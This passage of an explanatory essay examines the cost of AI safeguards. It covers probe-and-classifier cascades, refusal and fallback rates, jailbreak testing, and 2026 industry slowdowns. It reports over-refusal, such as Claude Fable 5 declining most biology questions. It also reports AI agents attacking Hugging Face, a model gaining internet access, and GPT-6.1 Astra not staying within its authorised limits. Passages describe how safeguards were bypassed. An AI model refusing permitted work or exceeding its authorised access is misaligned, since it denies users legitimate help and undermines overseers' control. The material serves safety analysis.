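Here a holds the activations from all the layers, and training sets the weights w and the constant b. The main model has already calculated a, so the probe only has to multiply and add. For a 27-billion-parameter open model, Cunningham and colleagues estimate that a probe takes about 377,000 operations per token. A separate four-billion-parameter classifier would take about 8 billion operations, or roughly 21,000 times as many.

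Training the probe is harder because each label covers a whole exchange, but the probe must score every token. Two exchanges can begin with the same harmless sentences, and only one may turn harmful. Ordinary training would push the probe towards a 50% chance of harm throughout the shared opening. Cunningham and colleagues therefore average the scores over 16 tokens and weight the loss at each position in proportion to exp(z), where z is the averaged score. Positions with low scores then hardly count, so the probe can treat the opening as harmless. A confident false alarm in a harmless exchange gets a large weight, which is appropriate because one alarm can block the rest of an answer.

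In the final system, the probe runs on every exchange. When it flags one, the larger classifier scores it too, and the system combines the two scores with weights of 0.55 for the probe and 0.45 for the classifier. The pair is a small ensemble, and its members are more independent than two separate classifiers would be. On about 7,000 exchanges from earlier attacks, the larger classifier's scores were less correlated with the probe's than with the smaller classifier's. Pairing the larger classifier with the probe also stopped more attacks than pairing it with the smaller classifier. Cunningham and colleagues chose the best weights for each pair on the test data itself, which makes the results look slightly better than they should, although equal weights worked almost as well for the pair with the probe.

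During a month of traffic to Claude Sonnet 4.5, the probe forwarded about 5.5% of exchanges to the updated classifier. That classifier uses about half as much computation as the whole older system, so the formula predicts a total of roughly 0.055 × 50%, or 2.8%, of the older system's computation. The measured figure was 3.5%.

### How much better the new system is

Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* reports that added computation fell from 23.7% to about 1%, and that the refusal rate fell by 87%, to 0.05%. However, the 23.7% is relative to the computation needed to run Claude 3.5 Sonnet, while the 1% is relative to Claude Opus 4.0, which needs more, so the same checks would add a smaller percentage. The table's fall from 100% to 3.5% is a fairer comparison, and is still a nearly 29-fold reduction.

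The fall in refusals is less certain. The earlier 0.38-point increase was about 19 conversations in a sample of 5,000, which was not statistically significant. In the like-for-like comparison, refusals fell only from 0.073% to 0.050%, and both intermediate systems refused less than the final one. At a rate of 0.05%, a single user would rarely be refused, but a service with a billion queries a day would refuse 500,000 of them, and many of those refusals could be mistakes.

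The evidence on robustness is encouraging but thin. Testers spent about 1,700 hours on the final system and found one high-risk vulnerability and no universal jailbreak. At the older system's rate of discovery, 198,000 attempts would reveal 3.7 vulnerabilities on average, with a 12% chance of revealing one or none. The tests of the two systems also used different questions, rewards and guarded models. The reward programme found no universal jailbreak in the two-stage cascade without a probe either, but expert testers outside the programme did, with substantial effort and automated tools.

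An attacker can reuse a vulnerability until Anthropic fixes it, so finding one in 198,000 attempts also doesn't mean that the system fails five times in a million uses.

### What the user loses when a check fires

The simplest way to handle a flagged request is to refuse it, sometimes halfway through an answer. When Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, it began passing many flagged requests to a weaker "fallback" model instead. At first, Claude Opus 4.8 handled most requests about biology and chemistry and many about cybersecurity. Anthropic said that fallbacks happened in fewer than 5% of sessions on average, and that it had deliberately made the classifiers cautious.

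The rate for individual users can differ greatly from the average. Artificial Analysis (2026), which compares AI models, recorded fallbacks in about 8% of its test tasks, mostly on science questions. *Claude Fable 5's Benchmark Problems* reports that Fable 5 refused about 35% of the tasks in Agents' Last Exam, a test of long projects. Another evaluator, Vals AI, found that Fable 5 refused nearly all questions on biology and cybersecurity, so a biologist paying for it would mostly have received answers from Opus 4.8.

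Fallbacks also make benchmark scores harder to interpret. The Artificial Analysis score for Fable 5 includes answers from Opus 4.8, so it measures the two models together. Vals AI published one score that included the fallback answers and another that counted every refusal as a failure.

Some of this loss was temporary. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) explains that the company launched with a very broad biology classifier because refining it first would have delayed the release by weeks or months. In August, after the company rewrote the constitution and retrained the classifier, fallbacks on biology fell by about 85% in its tests. The new classifier still blocks dual-use work such as virology and toxicology and, as a safety margin, some requests that are very likely harmless.

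Later models have narrower checks in some fields. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Opus 5* predicts that the model's cybersecurity classifiers will intervene about 85% less often than Fable 5's. For Claude Opus 5.5, the response depends on the subject, according to Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Opus 5*:

| Flagged request | Response |
|---|---|
| Offensive cybersecurity | Answer from Opus 4.8 |
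| Dual-use biology | Answer from Opus 5 |
| Some work on building advanced language models | Answer from Opus 5 |
| Attempts to extract the model's internal reasoning | Refusal with no fallback |

Anthropic says most requests don't trigger these fallbacks, but doesn't give a rate. The checks also cover files and search results, so text the user didn't write can trigger them. After a switch, the app stays on the weaker model until the user changes it back, so one flagged message can lower the quality of the rest of the conversation.

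Developers using Claude's API get a refusal when a request is declined, unless they have turned fallbacks on. Anthropic's *Refusals and fallback* notes that with fallbacks on, the user waits longer for the first words because the declined attempt comes first. The system usually sends later messages in the conversation straight to the weaker model for about an hour to avoid repeating that delay. If the weaker model is overloaded, the refusal stands. Anthropic also charges for some refusals that produce no text, in categories where it measures few false alarms.

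Falling back to a weaker model is a safe default only if that model can't cause the harm in question. It suits requests that are dangerous because the stronger model is unusually capable. It would not help prevent a mistaken payment, which a weaker model may be more likely to make. In such cases, the system should hand the decision to a person or do nothing.

A fallback also doesn't protect against attacks the classifiers miss. Testers found no universal jailbreak for Fable 5 in more than 1,000 hours of a reward programme, though the UK AI Security Institute made progress towards one. Fortune's *Anthropic debuts Claude Opus 5 with feature that lets users toggle between* (2026) reports that the US government temporarily placed export controls on Fable 5 after Amazon researchers said they could bypass its safeguards.

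### Effort that varies with the stakes

A model could also reason longer or check its work more often when a mistake would matter more. Current effort settings don't do this by themselves. Opus 5 has several levels, and the customer chooses one to balance cost against capability. Some models also adjust how long they reason to suit each request, within the chosen level.

Adjusting effort to difficulty is different from adjusting it to the stakes. A hard chess puzzle may take a lot of reasoning although a wrong answer harms nobody, while an instruction to delete a company's database is easy to carry out and may be ruinous. If q is the probability of a failure, h is the harm it would do, and d is the share of failures that an extra check would catch, the check is worth its cost c when

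q × h × d > c

A rule that decides when to run a check based only on how unsure the system is ignores how much a failure would cost. Suppose a check costs one cent and catches 90% of failures, which occur once in 10,000 uses. If a failure would cost $10, the check saves about a tenth of a cent per use on average and isn't worth running. If a failure would cost $100,000, the check saves $9 per use and is worth running. The rule would treat both cases the same because the system is equally unsure in each.

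Most of the methods described so far depend on detecting doubt. An ensemble can flag inputs on which its members disagree, and the system that solved the Towers of Hanoi kept voting when its first answers differed. Neither method uses extra computation to check an answer that is confidently wrong, even if the error would have severe consequences.

A separate filter can use the subject of a request as a rough measure of the stakes. Cunningham and colleagues describe safeguards at OpenAI in which a fast classifier detects whether a conversation concerns biology, and a slower check that uses more computation looks for harmful content only in the conversations it flags. A subject is probably easier to recognise than a disguised intention, so the fast classifier may miss fewer harmful requests than one that looks for attacks. But it also forwards harmless requests, such as homework questions about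 cells, which raises p and therefore the total computation.

Evidence that models can make this judgement themselves is much weaker. Cunningham and colleagues cite TARS, a 2025 method that adjusts how much computation a model uses to the complexity of the request, but complexity is again a poor guide to how much harm a wrong answer would do.

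## How small the penalty must be for developers to accept it

A probe can reduce the added computation to about 1%, but an ensemble of eight models multiplies the computation for every answer by eight, and a long test can delay a release for months. Whether a developer accepts such a penalty depends partly on what its rivals do.

### The argument from competition

Christiano described the problem in his 2017 essay *Directions and desiderata for AI alignment*, which called for secure, competitive and scalable methods. If safety has a large penalty, a developer that skips it gets a more capable system for the same money. By default, whoever accepts the largest risk of catastrophe will build the most efficient systems, and a cautious developer can't change this alone.

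Developers could avoid the problem by coordinating, for instance through laws that require enough spending on safety or restrict what anyone may deploy. Christiano thought such laws would be hard to enforce within one country and harder between countries, because a less prudent country could overtake one that held its industry back. He expected society to accept some loss of efficiency in the end. But a higher penalty makes coordination harder, presumably because a firm gains more by breaking the agreement. This is one reason he cares more than MIRI does about making aligned AI competitive with unaligned AI, according to AI Impacts' *Conversation with Paul Christiano*.

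### A share that shrinks towards zero

Christiano counts a method as competitive if the share of resources that goes to alignment research and extra computation at inference falls towards zero as systems grow more powerful. He chose such a strict test because it is very hard to predict how uncompetitive a method will be, and easy to be too optimistic.

Suppose a developer spends 10% of its budget on safety, and the budget then grows a hundredfold. If the necessary safety spending grows with the square root of the budget, its share falls to 1%. If it grows in proportion to the budget, the share stays at 10% and the method fails the test.

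The development cost of InstructGPT passes, since most of it did not depend on the model's size. An ensemble of five equal members fails, because the four extra members use four fifths of the computation at any model size. A linear probe probably passes, because it needs only one weight for each activation, while the number of weights in a layer grows roughly with the square of its width. But the larger classifier used with the probe may have to grow with the model it monitors.

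Testing for rare failures can add a large penalty, which doesn't shrink as use grows. Suppose a developer releases one model a year, expects U uses, and will tolerate F failures. The failure rate must be below F/U, and by the rule of three, the developer must run about 3U/F trials without a failure to show this. That is 3/F times as many runs as a year of real use, whatever the value of U. If the developer tolerates 100 failures a year, testing adds 3% to the computation. If it tolerates one, testing takes three times as much computation as customers' use. If more powerful systems did more harm when they failed, F would have to fall, and testing would add a larger share.

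A commenter on Christiano's essay objected that such demands may be both unattainable and unnecessary. Researchers might spend years looking for a provably robust method without finding one or proving that none exists. The systems developers build might still be robust enough never to fail catastrophically, in which case much of the research would have been useless. The objection rested on a doubt that conceptual thinking could ever reveal a fundamental obstruction, though the commenter held this view less firmly because such thinking has occasionally been very important.

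Christiano had given two reasons for keeping the demands. First, he had not yet seen a fundamental obstruction, so he thought there was a significant chance that researchers could meet the demands, perhaps after weakening them slightly. Second, if an obstruction did exist, understanding it in detail would help society build institutions that could cope with it. The second reason depends on how likely researchers are to find the obstruction, and the commenter doubted that they would. But the commenter's hopeful scenario also depends on luck, because a developer can't tell a system that never fails catastrophically from one that hasn't failed yet.

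### Turning a penalty into time

When developers are racing, a loss of ability matters mainly because it puts a developer behind. The research organisation Epoch AI combines many benchmark results into one number, the Epoch Capabilities Index. Its *AI capabilities progress has sped up* estimates that the best score has risen by about 15 points a year since April 2024. At that rate, a safety method that lowers a model's score by 1.25 points sets its developer back by about a month.

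This lag stays the same if the penalty is a fixed number of points. If safety work instead slows progress by 10%, the developer falls 1.5 points further behind each year and is six months behind after five years. The lag could grow even faster if developers use each model to help build the next.

Extra computation can also be converted, using the rate at which models get cheaper to run. Anthropic released Claude Haiku 5.5 in October 2026, about a year after Haiku 4.5, and International Business Times' *OpenAI vs Anthropic vs Gemini vs Grok* cites the company's claim that the new model costs about 75% less to run. If costs generally fell fourfold a year, a method that multiplied the cost of each answer by m would set a developer back by

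12 × ln(m) / ln(4) months

| Method | Multiplier | Time lost |
|---|---|---|
| Cascade with a probe | 1.01 | Under three days |
| First practical Constitutional Classifiers | 1.237 | Just under two months |
| Ensemble of eight | 8 | A year and a half |

These figures depend on one company's claim about one line of models, so only the large differences between them mean much.

Nobody has measured how much safety training lowers scores on the index, and a fall of 30 percentage points on three reasoning benchmarks can't be converted into index points. Small losses are also hard to detect, because Epoch AI's figures for one model, o1, differ by 0.4 points between editions, or about ten days of progress. More importantly, the index summarises average performance. A model that refused every question about biology might lose few points and still be useless to a biologist, and a large reduction in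 rare failures would barely change the score.

The conversion also measures a developer's distance from the trend, but its distance from its nearest rival may be what matters commercially. A developer two months ahead of its nearest rival can lose a month and stay in front, while one that is level with its rival would fall behind.

### What developers gave up in 2026

In February, Anthropic made this dependence on rivals part of its Responsible Scaling Policy, which governs how it develops potentially dangerous models. The policy had included a pledge to pause development if the company's safeguards were inadequate, but version 3.0 dropped it. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026) reported that the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor.

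In July, 1,171 employees of leading AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a statement that describes every company and country as under intense competitive pressure not to slow down alone. The signatories asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools for slowing down together.

Both leading companies nevertheless slowed down on their own within months, starting with OpenAI. After its agents attacked the software platform Hugging Face in July, OpenAI paused part of its reinforcement learning for two weeks and held back its largest planned run until late August, according to its *Path to Astra* (2026). It stopped training its most capable models again in September, when a research model gained limited access to the internet. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that training resumed 11 days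 after the incident, on October 1. OpenAI also shelved the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra because the model had not reliably stayed within the limits of what it was authorised to do, according to Reuters' *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026).

Anthropic paused its higher-risk reinforcement learning environments for several weeks, as it announced at the end of August in *Improving our alignment and security efforts*. In September its chief executive, Dario Amodei, published an essay calling for a slowdown to gain an extra year or two. *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (Berkowitz, 2026) reported that the four biggest AI companies endorsed a slower pace within nine hours, even if it meant less growth. Little of this was visible in their products. In the first days of October, Anthropic released Haiku 5.5, OpenAI began rolling out a new ChatGPT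 interface, and Google announced an agent for office work.

On November 30, Amodei announced a more substantial step. Anthropic had delayed pre-training its next model, the long and expensive first stage in which a model acquires its basic abilities, until at least January. He called the decision proactive and said no security incident had prompted it (Lotz, 2026, *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails*). The delay is six weeks or more, according to UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (2026). Anthropic had moved dozens of engineers from improving capabilities to safety, security and monitoring, and was moving more than 100 other employees. It kept its smaller research projects going, which will make up for some of the delay. Amodei said the company would extend the pause if security had not improved enough by January.

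| Step | Length | Index points at 15 a year |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's August pause in reinforcement learning | Two weeks | 0.6 |
| OpenAI's September pause | At most 11 days | 0.5 |
| Anthropic's delay to pre-training | At least six weeks | 1.7 or more |
| The slowdown Amodei asked for | One to two years | 15 to 30 |

The point losses in the first three rows assume that all progress stopped. Some progress continued, so the real losses were probably smaller. The figure in the last row is much larger. Fifteen points is nearly the whole gap between GPT-5 and GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI's leading models of August 2025 and September 2026.

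### Alone or together

In his November essay, Amodei proposed a longer delay for all developers than Anthropic will adopt on its own. Anthropic will wait 14 days after training each model that advances the frontier before using it in research on more capable ones. For federal law, he proposed an initial waiting period of about 60 to 90 days, according to UA.News. That is roughly four to six times as long, and regulators could extend it.

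This fits Christiano's argument fairly well. Acting alone, firms accepted penalties that lasted weeks, and they asked for help with anything longer. Fudan University describes a report that applies the same argument to a full pause. A laboratory that stopped while its competitors continued would fall behind technically and commercially without making the world much safer, so the report proposes a simultaneous, verified halt in several countries.

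Firms may also accept some kinds of penalty more readily than others. For example, Anthropic chose to let Claude Fable 5's broad biology classifier annoy biologists for a while rather than release the model late.

The evidence is thin, though, and some of it points the other way. OpenAI's pauses followed incidents that embarrassed it and exposed it to investigation, so continuing would also have hurt the company. Anthropic's delay had no such trigger, and it came nine months after the company dropped its pledge to pause. Anthropic could afford the delay better than most developers because it had raised $81.3 billion on the stock market 11 days earlier. A smaller or less advanced developer might not have accepted even a six-week delay.

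In an earlier case, Anthropic delayed a release alone. Amodei told the Council on Foreign Relations that the company held back the first version of Claude for roughly six months because it wasn't sure how safe the technology was. Claude was Anthropic's first product, so the company had no customers to lose, but six months is much longer than any delay either company announced in 2026.

Competitors who privately agree to slow down may be breaking the laws against cartels, and OpenAI asked members of Congress whether a joint slowdown would be legal. A slowdown required by law would be safer for the companies. Amodei wants Congress to let regulators ban the release of dangerous models. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, and its president, Greg Brockman, proposed limiting how far AI may surpass human intelligence and raising the limit as safety methods improve. They did not specify the government's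 role or what would happen to a company that broke the rules.

Any agreement also needs a measure that outsiders can check. OpenAI suggested perplexity, which reflects how well a model predicts text, as the nearest thing to an IQ for models. Its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, acknowledged that laboratories calculate it differently, which makes their figures hard to compare. Perplexity measures average ability, so a limit based on it could slow every developer without making any system more reliable.

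Critics suspect that Anthropic wants rules that would protect it from competitors. David Sacks, a former White House adviser on AI, accused the company of this in 2025. The economist Alex Tabarrok is less worried, because businesses have less power over rules that the public is watching closely. If Sacks is right, a firm's support for a shared penalty is poor evidence that it would accept a real loss, since the rules might hurt its rivals more.

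### Whether reliability pays for itself

Customers will pay for a system that makes fewer costly mistakes, so safety is not a pure loss, contrary to the argument from competition. Suppose a payment agent costs one cent per use and makes a $1,000 mistake once in 10,000 uses, which adds an average of ten cents per use. A second agent costs twice as much but makes the mistake only once in a million uses, so its total cost is about 2.1 cents per use instead of 11. The customer should choose the second agent, and its developer gains by accepting a 100% penalty.

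More generally, let a safety method add c to the cost of each use and lower the probability of a failure by Δq. Let h be the harm a failure does to the customer, and H the harm it does to everyone else. The customer will pay for the method if

Δq × h > c

but society benefits from it if

Δq × (h + H) > c

Competition favours the method when it is worth more to customers than it costs. When it is worth that much only to society as a whole, a developer that uses it loses business to one that doesn't. For example, suppose a failure costs the customer $1,000 and other people $1 million. Preventing one failure in 10,000 uses is then worth ten cents per use to the customer and about $100 to society. If the method added a dollar to the cost of each use, the benefit to society would far exceed the cost, but no customer would buy it. Helping someone make a biological weapon is a failure of this kind,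 because nearly all the harm falls on people who never used the system.

Customers must also be able to tell which system is more reliable. In 1,000 uses, the worse of the two payment agents has a 90% chance of making no serious mistake, so most customers who tried both would see no difference and might well choose the cheaper one. Independent tests would help, but they would also need millions of trials.

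Some evidence suggests that safety work helps developers commercially, or at least doesn't hurt them. People preferred InstructGPT to GPT-3, although probably mostly because it was more helpful. Anthropic's shares rose 16% on the day Amodei announced the delay, but a broker began recommending them and the company joined an MSCI stock index that same day, so it's hard to tell from the rise what investors thought of the delay. Reed Albergotti, an editor at Semafor, argues that a slowdown would help the laboratories financially, because each new model costs more than the last and investors would see a clearer path to profit. His argument supports a slowdown that every laboratory joins more strongly than it supports one laboratory slowing down first.

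Liability can bring the two conditions closer together. If developers have to pay for the harm their systems do to other people, H becomes part of their costs, and a method that prevents such harm can be worth its cost even when no customer asks for it. Amodei's proposals would keep companies liable for damage even if they had followed the rules. But a company can't pay more than it has, so liability gives the weakest incentive against the largest disasters.
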